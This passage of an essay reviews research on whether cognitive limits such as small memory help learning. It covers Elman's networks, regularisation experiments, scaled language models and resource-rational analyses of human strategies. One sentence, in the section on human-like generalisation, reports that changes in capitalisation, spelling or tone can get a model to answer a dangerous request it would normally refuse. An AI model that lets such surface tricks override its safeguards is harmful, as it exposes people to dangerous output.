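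The 1997 paper did not test the growing memory window, which matters more for Newport's hypothesis than staged input does. Rohde and Plaut argued that it was unlikely to help because Elman's limited-memory networks had learned less effectively than those with staged input. That is a weak inference, since Elman reported that the two kinds ended up equally good and differed in how long the first phase took. Rohde and Plaut also mentioned preliminary results consistent with their argument, and followed up with a longer paper, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999). The handbook chapter, which covers both of Elman's methods, describes that work as an extensive series of simulations in which starting small hurt except in very limited circumstances. Researchers have since tried growing memory windows in transformers, but for recurrent networks the burden of proof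 has been on the less-is-more side since 1999.

### Teaching people invented languages

Rohde and Plaut's networks didn't need a small memory, but people might. Psychologists have tested people by teaching them small invented languages, which lets the researchers control everything a learner hears. In a 2001 study by Kersten and Earles, adults who first heard such a language in small pieces learned it better than adults who heard full sentences from the beginning. This resembles Elman's staged input, and it counts against the idea that people, like Rohde and Plaut's networks, do just as well with everything at once. But Kersten and Earles simplified the input without limiting the learners' memories. Their experiment supports teaching a language in small pieces first, and it supports Newport only if a small memory has the same effect as simplified input.

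A second group of experiments gives learners inconsistent input. The idea came from deaf children who learn American Sign Language from parents who learned it late and use parts of its grammar erratically. Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, note that these children sign more consistently than their parents, a tendency psychologists call regularising. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, reproduced it in the laboratory with a language in which a small grammatical word appeared unpredictably. Adults copied the inconsistency, but many children aged five to seven who learned a similar language imposed a pattern of their own.

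Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, then looked for conditions in which adults would do the same. In their language, each noun appeared with its main determiner (a word like "the") 60 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent went to "noise" determiners, which could appear with any noun and varied in number from none to 16. With two noise determiners, each appeared 20 per cent of the time, and adults used the main one about 70 per cent of the time. With 16, each appeared 2.5 per cent of the time, and adults used the main one nearly 90 per cent of the time.

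Rarity alone didn't explain this. Hudson Kam and Newport found that adults learned all the rare determiners when these appeared consistently with particular nouns. In a direct comparison, children almost always regularised inconsistent forms, but adults did so only when the inconsistency was most complex. This fits Newport's idea that learners with limited memory lose track of rare or unreliable forms. On that view, children are overloaded sooner, but adults are too if the input is inconsistent enough.

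If memory is responsible, the effect should also appear outside language, and to some extent it does. Ferdinand and colleagues cite a 1957 experiment in which adults had to guess which light would flash next. With two lights flashing in a 60:40 ratio, their guesses followed the same ratio, but with three lights they guessed the most frequent one too often. Such studies are hard to compare because language tasks usually involve more things to remember. Florencia Reali and Griffiths had found that people reduced variation when learning words and increased it when predicting coin flips, but the word task had six objects and the coin task had one coin.

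Ferdinand and colleagues separated the two factors in an online experiment with 512 adults. Some learned nonsense names for objects and others watched coloured marbles come out of containers, and each person had to keep track of either one item or six. The researchers measured regularising with entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the time that each form appears. A 60:40 mixture has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 90:10 mixture 0.47, so someone who hears the former and produces the latter has removed about half of the variation. People regularised more with six items than with one, and more with words than with marbles, so both load and something specific to language affect regularising.

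After the main task, Ferdinand and colleagues asked people to estimate how often they had seen each form. Load and language both affected how people took in the frequencies and how they produced them, but only the changes in production made the output more regular. This agrees with an earlier study by Amy Perfors, which tried seven ways of burdening adults while they learned an invented language and found that none affected how much they regularised. In adults, an overloaded memory therefore seems to change what people say more than what they learn. This is a problem for Newport's hypothesis if it is meant to explain how children come to know a grammar. However, neither experiment tested children, whose memories may fail earlier in the process.

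Work on tired or distracted adults gives more direct support for less-is-more. In *Less is more* (2021), Dutch speakers spent two days rapidly reciting strings of syllables in which, without their knowing it, the position of one sound depended on another. Depleting their cognitive resources improved their learning. The proposed explanation is that adults' stronger control over their own thinking interferes with the unconscious learning that languages require. On this account, childhood is an advantage because children have less of that control, rather than because of their memory span. The study tested only a pattern of sounds, which is a small part of learning a language.

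### How far regularising takes the argument

The finding that children regularise inconsistent input more than adults do is the evidence for less-is-more that has held up best, but regularising is not the same as learning better. A learner who regularises reproduces the speech around them less accurately, and whether that is an improvement depends on why the speech varies. Deaf children of late signers benefit, because their parents' inconsistency is mostly error and a consistent grammar is easier to use. But English speakers alternate between "a" and "an" by rule, and a child who settled on one of them would be wrong. Children usually learn variation that follows a rule, but in a few experiments they have regularised that too, so their bias towards consistency could also make them learn an intact language less accurately.

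The broader hypothesis, that a small memory makes children better language learners in general, has less support. Brooks and Kempe (2019), in *More is more in language learning*, reviewed the evidence and found little sign that limited capacity helps. They suggest that children benefit from knowing less than adults do, because having fewer settled expectations lets them draw conclusions more flexibly. Newport and Elman had proposed almost the reverse, that limited capacity helps by narrowing the possibilities a child considers. Both accounts predict that children will learn better than adults, so comparing the two groups can't decide between them. An experiment that changed learners' memory but not their prior knowledge would come closer to deciding, and the depletion study is one of the few of that kind.

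Brooks and Kempe also question Elman's reason for appealing to children's growing memory, which was that it was unclear whether adults simplify their grammar when they talk to children. In the research they review, children benefit from hearing less complex speech early on, and richer vocabulary and grammar also help them master the language. Parents may therefore provide some of the progression from simple to complex that Elman attributed to memory, in which case children could benefit from starting small even if a small memory does not help.

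## The case that large-scale training makes imposed limits unnecessary

Rohde and Plaut's networks learned well without starting small, and modern AI suggests that this result may hold generally. If a learner with plenty of data and computation can find good biases on its own, capping its memory or simplifying its input will help little and may do harm.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error. It argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have been by far the most effective, and that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long ...". Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the same amount of computation, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation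 keeps getting cheaper, and much more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Sutton draws this lesson from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

Sutton's argument about knowledge also applies to limits such as a small memory, because a limit also commits the learner to a preference in advance. A network with a fading memory always favours nearby words. One with perfect recall can learn from its data that nearby words usually matter more, and can also learn the exceptions, such as a definition on the first page of a contract that fixes what a word means on the last page. The built-in preference helps when data are scarce, because the network doesn't have to discover the pattern, but with plentiful data the network will discover it anyway, and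 the fading memory only makes the exceptions harder to handle.

The lesson depends on available computation continuing to grow, but a person's is limited to one brain. It therefore conflicts with the engineering claim that limits would improve neural networks, but not with Griffiths's explanation of why people think as they do. It is also a generalisation from history, so we can't use it to work out how much data and computation a particular task will need.

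### Flexible learners that still generalise

An older argument for restricting learners is that a learner that can represent almost any rule can memorise its examples, so it seems that a good learner must have few rules to choose from. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky applied this reasoning to children, arguing that they hear too little to work out a grammar from evidence alone and so must be born with a Universal Grammar that rules out most possible grammars. This would also explain why the world's languages have so much in common.

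In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that linguists who infer hard restrictions on learning from how well children generalise are confusing what a learner can learn with what it tends to learn. Networks large enough to memorise all their training data often generalise better than smaller ones, because training steers them towards simple solutions without ruling out complicated ones. People might still have hard restrictions or memory limits, but linguists need other evidence to show it.

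Futrell and Mahowald's evidence includes tests of grammar. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, had to choose between "are" and "is" in sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". It gave the correct verb a higher probability in every test sentence with a plural subject and in 79 per cent of those with a singular subject. People choose correctly about 85 per cent of the time.

A model might pass this test because it has seen many similar sentences, so Ahuja and colleagues removed them from the training data. They trained networks on English-like text in which every verb came directly after its subject. This text fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. On new sentences such as "the key to the cabinets is on the table", the networks followed the subject, as people do. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) add in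 their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, that the training task matters too. In 2018, recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. When Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, their networks learned the rule based on sentence structure. A designer can therefore change a learner's bias by changing its training task, without reducing its memory or data.

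### Pretraining as a source of bias

Griffiths has also contributed to this side of the argument. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks of the time could not explain human thought because they lacked compositionality, the ability to recombine familiar parts. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", but nothing in those networks guaranteed that they could do the same. Griffiths and colleagues reply in *Whither symbols* that large language models now recombine ideas well enough to write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. They also cite evidence of productivity, the ability to produce new structures. About 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences, and most of its new text was grammatical.

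Even with better designs, networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still often fail to generalise systematically. Scale and the right kind of practice helped. Pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a huge and varied body of text before it is given a particular task, provides some of that practice. The text contains many small tasks, such as continuing a list or following a pattern set earlier on the page, so Griffiths and colleagues regard pretraining as a form of meta-learning. A pretrained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without changes to its weights. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch.

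Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a small scale in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. They gave a two-layer transformer seven images with a hidden ranking, from A at the top to G at the bottom. The prompt showed how each image compared with its neighbours, and the network had to say which of two images ranked higher. In training, these two images were always neighbours. The network generally failed when the researchers then asked about images further apart, such as B and D, because it had learned to find the matching pair in its prompt and copy the answer. The exceptions were some pairs that included A or G.

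Geerts and colleagues then pretrained a network of the same design on a different task, working out a linear rule from examples of inputs and outputs. This network did infer the order of images that were not neighbours, and like people and monkeys, it was more accurate the further apart the images were in the order. Geerts and colleagues explain that the task encourages the network to give each image a single score, so if B scores above C and C scores above D, B must score above D.

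The pretrained network generalised even though it could look up its prompt just as well as the network that failed. A memory limit might also have prevented the failure, since copying works only if the network can look up its prompt exactly, but here pretraining was enough. However, the pretraining exercise was narrow and happened to have the structure the new task required, so the experiment doesn't show that varied text will supply every bias a learner needs. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues in *Rich data drive generalization* that variety itself helps, even when the variation has nothing to do with the generalisation in question.

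### Getting the bias without the limit

Designers who know which bias they want can try to train it in directly. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) describes a way to do this. The method starts with a Bayesian model that defines a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the rule "an A, then one or more Cs, then either F or B" allows ACF and ACCB but not AF. The prior gives a higher probability to languages with shorter definitions.

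McCoy and Griffiths drew languages at random from this prior and used MAML to find starting weights from which a recurrent network could learn any of them quickly. They then tested the network on 56 new languages, comparing the strings to which it gave the highest probability with the most common strings in each language. An identical network without these starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach the same level. The network with them nearly matched the Bayesian learner and took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, whereas the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

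Unlike the Bayesian learner, the network could also learn from ordinary English. McCoy and Griffiths trained it on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children. They measured its predictions by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The bias reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped more when data were scarce, reducing perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 in a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, about 270,000 words.

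The bias also improved out-of-distribution generalisation where it suited the task. Many of the formal languages allow a unit to repeat any number of times, and the network became better at English sentences with the same kind of repetition, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". When McCoy and Griffiths excluded such sentences from one broad set of grammar tests, the two networks scored almost the same, at 73.3 and 73.2 per cent.

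*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network did not acquire a prior. A Bayesian prior influences learning throughout, whereas MAML only chooses where learning starts, and after that the network tries to fit its examples. In the original tests on small training sets, the network went through each set only 6 or 15 times. When Well and colleagues let it continue for about 55 passes, its fit to the training strings kept improving but its predictions of new strings got worse, especially in languages that allow a wide variety of strings.

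They also tested the network on a language in which each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 As, it scored perfectly on the 25 most common strings. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 As, and for longer strings it predicted the end too early. Training on 100,000 examples raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, so it would be right at any length. This kind of network can represent the rule too, so the failure came from how it learned.

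Well and colleagues examined only one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths had released, and they measured counting in only two languages. Even so, their results complicate the idea that a learner can have a useful bias without a limit. On these formal languages, the network kept its advantage only when training stopped early, which is itself a limit on computation. The network still learned far more from a few examples than one without the special starting weights, so the approach shows that a designer can supply useful bias without restricting a learner's memory or what it can represent.

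### The data gap

The main objection to the case for scale is that large models use far more data than people. In their commentary *A promise of LLMs*, Wilcox and Newport (2026) compare 30 trillion words for a large model with about 100 million for a person. They report that "BabyLM" models, which are trained on roughly human amounts of text, still fall short of people.

Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, found that language models can predict how people's brains respond to language even when trained on only about as much language as a child encounters. But a model can do that without having mastered the language.

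Futrell and Mahowald accept that the gap is real but dispute what it shows. Networks with built-in grammatical structure, such as those made to process sentences as trees, learn from somewhat less data but remain far behind children. Closing the gap might therefore take a better general learning method, a different training regime or, as Griffiths also suggests, experience of the world beyond words. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald treat learning from human-sized data as an open question, and say it would be informative if some structures proved impossible to learn that way.

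An engineer can argue that data efficiency hardly matters if there is enough data. This argument works well for English, which has trillions of words online, but poorly for most of the world's languages. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that language models work best where internet-scale text exists. Where nobody can collect more text, data is limited whether or not the designer imposes a limit, so a good built-in bias becomes valuable again.

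### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Defenders of large-scale training sometimes argue that comparing a child's language input with a model's is unfair, because evolution pretrained the human brain over millions of years. On this view, a child's five years of speech are only the last stage of training, and the trillions of words a model is trained on correspond to the evolution that came before.

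If evolution did something like pretraining, it can't have passed on the same kind of result. A pretrained language model has learned the vocabulary and grammar of particular languages. Babies are born without this knowledge, and a baby adopted abroad will learn whatever language people speak there. McCoy and Griffiths make a similar point when they explain why large pretrained models are unrealistic as models of a newborn. Pretraining gives a network information it can use later, whereas people seem to be born with an ability to learn.

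The genome is also too small to hold anything like a trained model's weights. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, which makes roughly 0.8 gigabytes for the whole body. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would fill 200 gigabytes even at one bit each. We could instead have inherited compact instructions for building a brain that learns well, and the computational psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that we did. He notes that mice learn to move around and handle objects with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours and no massive body of training data. He thinks that brains are built from the start to model the world and plan actions in it.

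A direct test would give a network broad experience that contained no human language, then see whether it could learn English from as much data as a child gets. McCoy and Griffiths's experiment comes closest, because it used many artificial languages to set the network's starting weights, then trained the network on English from parents' speech. With the full 8.5 million words of English, those starting weights helped very little. This result counts against the idea that any language-like pretraining will close the gap between networks and children. However, they used one simple prior and a fairly small network, and did not intend their method to model evolution, so a richer prior might do much better.

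Even if the evolutionary reply is right, it supports only part of the case for scale. It would explain how children can learn from so little and support giving machines a bias through earlier training. But evolution shaped the whole learner, so the starting state it supplied may include a small memory and a long childhood. The reply leaves open whether children learn well despite those limits or partly because of them.

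### Why success does not show human-like generalisation

The strongest models of 2026 use language well. In their April reply, Futrell and Mahowald point out that people can now hold long, coherent conversations with these models. They also asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a question that some critics had used to argue that models don't grasp grammar. The question is whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both an alien creature and the act of pleasing. Claude gave the answer the critics had wanted, and added that the answer might differ if the subject and object of "glart" had the reverse of their roles in the English verb "please". Futrell and Mahowald were not sure how to answer the question.

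Models may not reach such answers the way people do. Tenenbaum notes that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, one of the hardest American school mathematics contests, but got less than 75 per cent on a contest for eight- to ten-year-olds. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.2, so this gap may have closed. It still shows that a model can succeed on hard problems without succeeding on easy ones, which is rare in people. Griffiths and colleagues also note that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it should refuse.

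Futrell and Mahowald still expect similarity between models and people, citing the "contravariance principle", which holds that a hard problem has few good solutions, so different systems that solve it will probably end up alike. Networks trained to recognise objects, for instance, developed stages of processing that resemble those in the primate brain. Wilcox and Newport reply that learning from 30 trillion words may be a very different problem from learning from 100 million. Griffiths makes the same point about limits. Having little data is part of what makes language hard for people, and a system without that constraint may have many more solutions available.

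Researchers have looked for such differences with "impossible" languages, invented languages whose rules no human language seems to use. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) concludes from earlier studies that models often learn many of these as easily as real ones, and takes this as evidence that models lack human biases. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls the models useless for linguistics, partly because human language needs so little input to develop.

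Futrell and Mahowald answer that in the study by Kallini and colleagues, which they co-authored, every impossible version of English was harder for models to learn than English itself. They add that people can learn impossible languages too, as in a 2003 experiment where volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. The disagreement is partly about degree. Wilcox and Newport cite a 2025 comparison in which models preferred natural patterns less strongly than people do.

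Wilcox and Newport also note that language models, like adults, often don't regularise inconsistent input the way children do. Newport's hypothesis would predict this because adults and large models both have more memory than children, and Brooks and Kempe's rival account would predict it because both know much more than children.

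## Do limits explain the strategies people use?

Griffiths argues that cognitive limits shaped how people think. If so, people should use the strategies that give the best results for the effort. Psychologists have tested this prediction on planning, choosing and remembering, and people's strategies often match it. Critics object that a theorist can always find a limit that makes a strategy look sensible. Other researchers agree that the limits and strategies are related, but think the limits result from how people learn.

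### How resource-rational analysis works

Resource-rational analysis explains behaviour as the best use of limited computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe five steps. The analyst states the problem that people are solving, then assumes a set of mental operations they could use and the computational resources each one takes. Next, the analyst works out which possible strategy best balances performance against the resources it uses, and compares this strategy with what people do. If the two differ, the analyst revises the assumptions and repeats the process.

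In the light-guessing experiments, people's guesses follow the ratio of the flashes, although they would score better by always choosing the more frequent light. Lieder and Griffiths cite an analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues, who assumed that people decide by imagining outcomes and that each imagined outcome takes time. Suppose the left light flashes 70 per cent of the time, pressing a button takes one second and imagining an outcome takes a twentieth of a second. Someone who imagines one outcome and chooses it will press left 70 per cent of the time and be right 58 per cent of the time, which gives 0.55 correct guesses a second. Someone who imagines three outcomes and follows the majority will be right 61 per cent of the time, but will make only 0.53 correct guesses a second. Under these assumptions it is best to imagine just one outcome, and doing so makes guesses follow the ratio of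 the flashes, as people's do.

The result depends heavily on which mental operations the analyst assumes people use. A person who remembered that the left light is more common could always choose it and be right 70 per cent of the time without imagining anything. The analyst therefore needs a reason to think that people decide by imagining outcomes.

Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have usually found good shortcuts already, not that people work out the best strategy in their heads. They also don't expect people always to match the optimum. When people judge which way a set of dots is moving, for instance, they gather more evidence than the best balance of speed and accuracy requires. Lieder and Griffiths' method starts by assuming that people use their resources well, so a model that fits doesn't prove that they do. The fit is better evidence when researchers decide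 in advance how much time and mental effort count against a strategy, and when rival models that ignore time and effort predict behaviour less well.

### Planning with a simplified map

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied what people leave out when they plan a route. Their participants moved a dot through mazes containing several obstacles. A planner could take all of them into account, or plan as if some weren't there. The value of a simplified map c is

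value(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan for a maze containing only the obstacles in c, and U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real maze, where each move loses one point. The last term, |c|, is the number of obstacles on the map. If ignoring an obstacle would waste four moves, including it gains four points and loses one. Including an obstacle in a corner that nobody would enter gains nothing, so the best map leaves it out. An obstacle far from the best route can still matter if it blocks an apparent shortcut, because anyone who ignored it would plan to go that way.

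In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle, and they were generally more aware of those the model included in its map. In a harder test with 78 people, some obstacles were far from the best route but important for planning it. Participants then saw two obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

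People might remember these obstacles because they stand out, or because moving through the maze drew attention to them. Ho and colleagues therefore showed 88 other people the same patterns for the same length of time, but gave them a task that needed no planning. Another 80 followed a trail of markers along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The model still predicted the planners' memories after Ho and colleagues accounted for what these two groups remembered. The researchers also compared the model with ten other explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the route and side effects of searching for a route. On all nine measures, removing the model from the combined analysis worsened the fit the most or second most.

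This is good evidence that people simplify problems in a useful way, but it doesn't explain how they find the right simplification. The researchers' program planned with every subset of the seven obstacles, 128 in all, which takes far more work than planning once with the complete maze. Ho and colleagues don't suggest that people do this, and they leave the question of what people do instead for later research. A limited thinker would need a way to find a good map with much less computation. The mazes were also small, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that earlier work on this theory kept to simple settings for experimental control.

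### Choosing subgoals

Griffiths used the Rubik's cube to argue that people break problems into subgoals because their computation is limited. Subgoals can greatly reduce the computation needed. If a journey takes eight steps with three choices at each, there are 6,561 possible sequences to consider. A traveller who first plans a route to a halfway point and then plans onwards from there considers only 81 sequences for each half, or 162 in all.

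Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, turned this idea into a model. A plan scores lower the more steps it has and the longer it takes to find, and the best subgoals are those that give the highest average score over all the journeys someone might need to make. Which subgoals are best depends on how the traveller searches. A subgoal hinders someone who wanders at random, because they would probably reach the destination without passing through it.

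Correa and colleagues tested the model on 30 networks, picked at random from the 11,117 networks of eight locations in which every location can be reached from every other. They analysed data from 806 people, each of whom practised finding routes in one network and then said which locations they would use as subgoals. Of the theories that derive subgoals from some purpose, the one that fitted best assumed that people look one step ahead, then start again and look two steps ahead, and so on. This search repeats a lot of work but needs little memory. The theory fitted better than those in which people choose subgoals to divide the network into regions or to describe its best routes compactly.

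A simple rule did better still. It chooses the locations that lie on the largest share of shortest routes between other places. Across the 11,117 networks, this rule and the search model tended to choose the same locations, so Correa and colleagues suggest that people use the rule instead of the full calculation because it takes less computation. But people might also choose central places out of habit, without considering the effort of searching. The subgoals they named were only loosely connected to the routes they took. When several shortest routes were available, people took one consistent with the subgoal they later named in 75.3 per cent of cases, against 70.5 per cent expected by chance.

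### When a network learns rules of thumb

People often decide on the basis of only part of the information they have. Suppose film A has a higher rating on a trusted website, while film B has a famous director and an Oscar. Someone who looks only at the most reliable clue, the rating, will choose A. Someone who counts the points in each film's favour will choose B. These are two well-known rules of thumb, one-reason decision-making and equal weighting. A more careful person would give each clue its own weight. The corresponding formula is

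P(A is better) = Φ(w·x / √2σ),

where x lists how far A is ahead of B on each clue, w lists the weights, σ is the amount of noise in how good each film turns out to be, and Φ converts the result into a probability. One-reason decision-making keeps only one clue, and equal weighting uses a single weight for all of them.

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) tested whether a limited learner would discover these rules for itself in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*. They used meta-learning to train a recurrent network on many choices of this kind, and penalised it for the computational resources it used. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes this as controlling the number of bits needed to represent the network. The network learned one-reason decision-making when it was told which clues mattered most, and equal weighting when it was told only that every clue counted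 in an option's favour. When it was told neither, it learned a separate weight for each clue. In three experiments, most people switched between the rules as the model predicted. Earlier studies gave people different information, which may explain why they disagreed about whether people use rules of thumb.

The limit explains only part of this pattern. Even an unlimited learner would start with equal weights if it knew only that every clue counts in an option's favour, because it would have no reason yet to trust one clue more than another. If it knew only the clues' ranking, it would normally give the second clue less weight than the first, but not ignore it. The limit's main effect is to keep the learner using a simple rule when a more complicated one would be slightly more accurate. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) emphasises what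 people expect real-world tasks to be like, and includes the two rules of thumb only as comparison models.

Experiments that change people's limits can separate the two explanations. In one, cited by Binz and colleagues, Bröder and Schiffer classified 72 per cent of participants as relying on the best single clue when their working memory was heavily loaded, compared with 56 per cent when it was not. Other researchers have found the same shift in older people and in people under emotional stress. But in an experiment by Ben Newell and colleagues, few people followed the one-reason rule completely, even when they had to pay a high fee to see each clue.

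### Remembering tunes and working out orders

In Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, the limited resources are memory and search. Their model remembers a tune by finding a short program that produces it. "Start at D and climb three steps", for example, is shorter than a list of the four notes. The model tries to minimise

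d + βR,

where d is the number of wrong notes, R is the length of the program and β is the price of memory. If β is 1, it will accept one wrong note in return for a program two units shorter. A second limit restricts how many programs it can try and how far back it can revise its earlier choices. It stores useful programs in a library, so that later tunes with the same patterns are easier to learn.

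Zhou and colleagues had 96 people learn short pieces of melody, play them back from memory and guess how they continued. Participants got 46 per cent of the notes wrong in playback, compared with 83 per cent for random guessing. Their most common identifiable mistake was playing a simpler pattern than the real one, which happened more than five times as often as copying earlier notes. They also tended to pause where the model would begin a new program. The full model fitted 53 of the 96 people better than any of four simpler models did. It also best predicted how people continued the tunes, though its predictions of who would make more errors correlated weakly with people's actual errors (r = 0.23).

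In simulations, a moderate penalty on memory use made the model more likely to build longer patterns out of reusable parts. When the penalty was close to zero, the model stuck to short, safe programs. When it was extremely large, keeping a second library for patterns within a single tune no longer gave the model an advantage. These results aren't evidence that a smaller memory helps people learn, because the score for new tunes counts program length as well as wrong notes, and so favours short programs by definition. Among the participants, those whose behaviour suggested more memory and computation made fewer errors.

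The practice and time that a method requires can also affect whether a person uses it or an alternative. Most people know that a windmill is larger than a toaster without thinking about it. But if they hear that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, they have to reason step by step to compare Leo with Zoe. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, point out that looking up a learned order is quick but requires earlier practice, whereas reasoning works immediately on new items but takes longer the further apart they are in the order. They taught 40 people the order of seven items. When people compared two of these items, they were more accurate the further apart the items were. When they compared new items, with the relations displayed, they were slower and less accurate as the distance increased.

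Of 18 large language models, 15 showed the same reversal in accuracy, and nearly all the models tested needed more reasoning text for distant pairs of new items. This supports the idea that computational demands shape strategies, because quite different systems respond to them in similar ways. It also means that such strategies are not unique to humans.

### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

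In a commentary published alongside Lieder and Griffiths's article, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the theory becomes empty if any feature of the brain can count as a limit, because whatever people do would then be the best their brains were capable of at that moment. They added that limits on memory and computation leave many errors unexplained. For example, people drive drunk, hundreds have died taking selfies, and parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord. People can also recognise hundreds of faces from school but not remember a ten-digit passport number. Davis and Marcus doubt that the usual limits are fixed properties of the brain, since ordinary people can train themselves to remember far more with mnemonic tricks.

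Lieder and Griffiths replied that they assume people use their limited resources well as a way to generate hypotheses, not to prove that people are rational. Deciding how long to think also takes thought, so even an ideal limited thinker will sometimes act too quickly and sometimes think for too long. They therefore judge a strategy by its average results over all the situations for which people are adapted, so a few disasters cannot show that it uses resources poorly. They suggested that human memory may suit problems that mattered in evolution, such as navigation and dealing with other people, at the expense of remembering long numbers.

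The point about averages is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test with examples of bad decisions. The suggestion about memory needs a further assumption about which problems mattered to our ancestors, and an analyst could choose that assumption to fit the facts too.

Other commentators worried about how analysts choose the limits. Ma and Woodford objected that there was no principled way to choose them. Bates, Sims and Jacobs wanted analysts to express every limit as a capacity for information, to rule out "just-so" explanations. Cvetomir Dimov pointed out that many successful analyses hardly depend on any particular mental limit, which makes them similar to ordinary studies of the best way to do a task. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that identifying people's limits is a serious bottleneck. They replied that analysts should base the limits on evidence or test them, and that a shortage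 of time is a different kind of limit from a small memory. They had seen no sign that researchers were leaving unsuccessful analyses unpublished, but thought it plausible.

It is hard to tell whether poor performance comes from a tight limit, a bad strategy or both. Lieder and Griffiths assume that the strategy is good, which lets them infer the limit. This is a reasonable way to look for limits, but limits inferred this way aren't evidence that the strategy is good. Testing that requires measuring the limit separately, or changing it and seeing whether the strategy changes as predicted.

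The experiments on planning and melody partly answer this objection. Ho and colleagues set in advance the penalty for considering an obstacle, and Correa and colleagues derived the penalty for a subgoal from the running time of known search methods. Zhou and colleagues estimated each person's limits from their recall, but then used them to predict how that person would continue a tune. However, none of these researchers measured a person's capacity on a separate task or changed it. The memory-load experiments come closer to answering the objection, because the experimenter changes the limit without changing the choice.

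### Limits as the price of shared learning

These studies all take human limits as given and try to explain people's strategies from them. But the limits could themselves be a result of how people learn. *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, a 2021 review by Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen, suggests that people have trouble doing several things at once because of a trade-off between learning easily and processing many things together. Some tasks are easy to combine, but *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* points out that we can't plan a grocery list while doing long sums in our heads.

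Adding up a bill and remembering a phone number both use the mind's representation of numbers. Because the tasks share it, a child who learns about numbers for one purpose can use the knowledge for others. But if someone tries to do both tasks at once, the numbers from one interfere with the numbers from the other. Separate representations would prevent this, but people would then have to learn about numbers afresh for every task. On this view, the sharing that helps people learn quickly also makes it hard for them to do two things at once.

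*No Coincidence, George*, a preprint by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, gives a similar explanation for the small number of items people can handle at once, a problem it calls the "curse of generalization". Suppose a brain has to represent objects in ten colours and ten shapes. It could have one unit for each of the 100 combinations, or ten units for colours and ten for shapes. The second arrangement is more compact and can represent a purple star even if the learner has never seen one. But a red square and a blue circle shown together would activate the units for red, blue, square and circle, and so would a red circle and a blue square. The learner has to look at the objects one at a time to keep them apart. With a unit for every combination, it could handle both at once, but a purple star would be new to it.

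Frankland, Webb and colleagues described the trade-off mathematically and reproduced human capacity limits in a neural model of several standard tasks. Their work shows that sharing representations could cause such limits, but not that human limits arose this way. Human limits may also have other causes, such as the brain's energy use.

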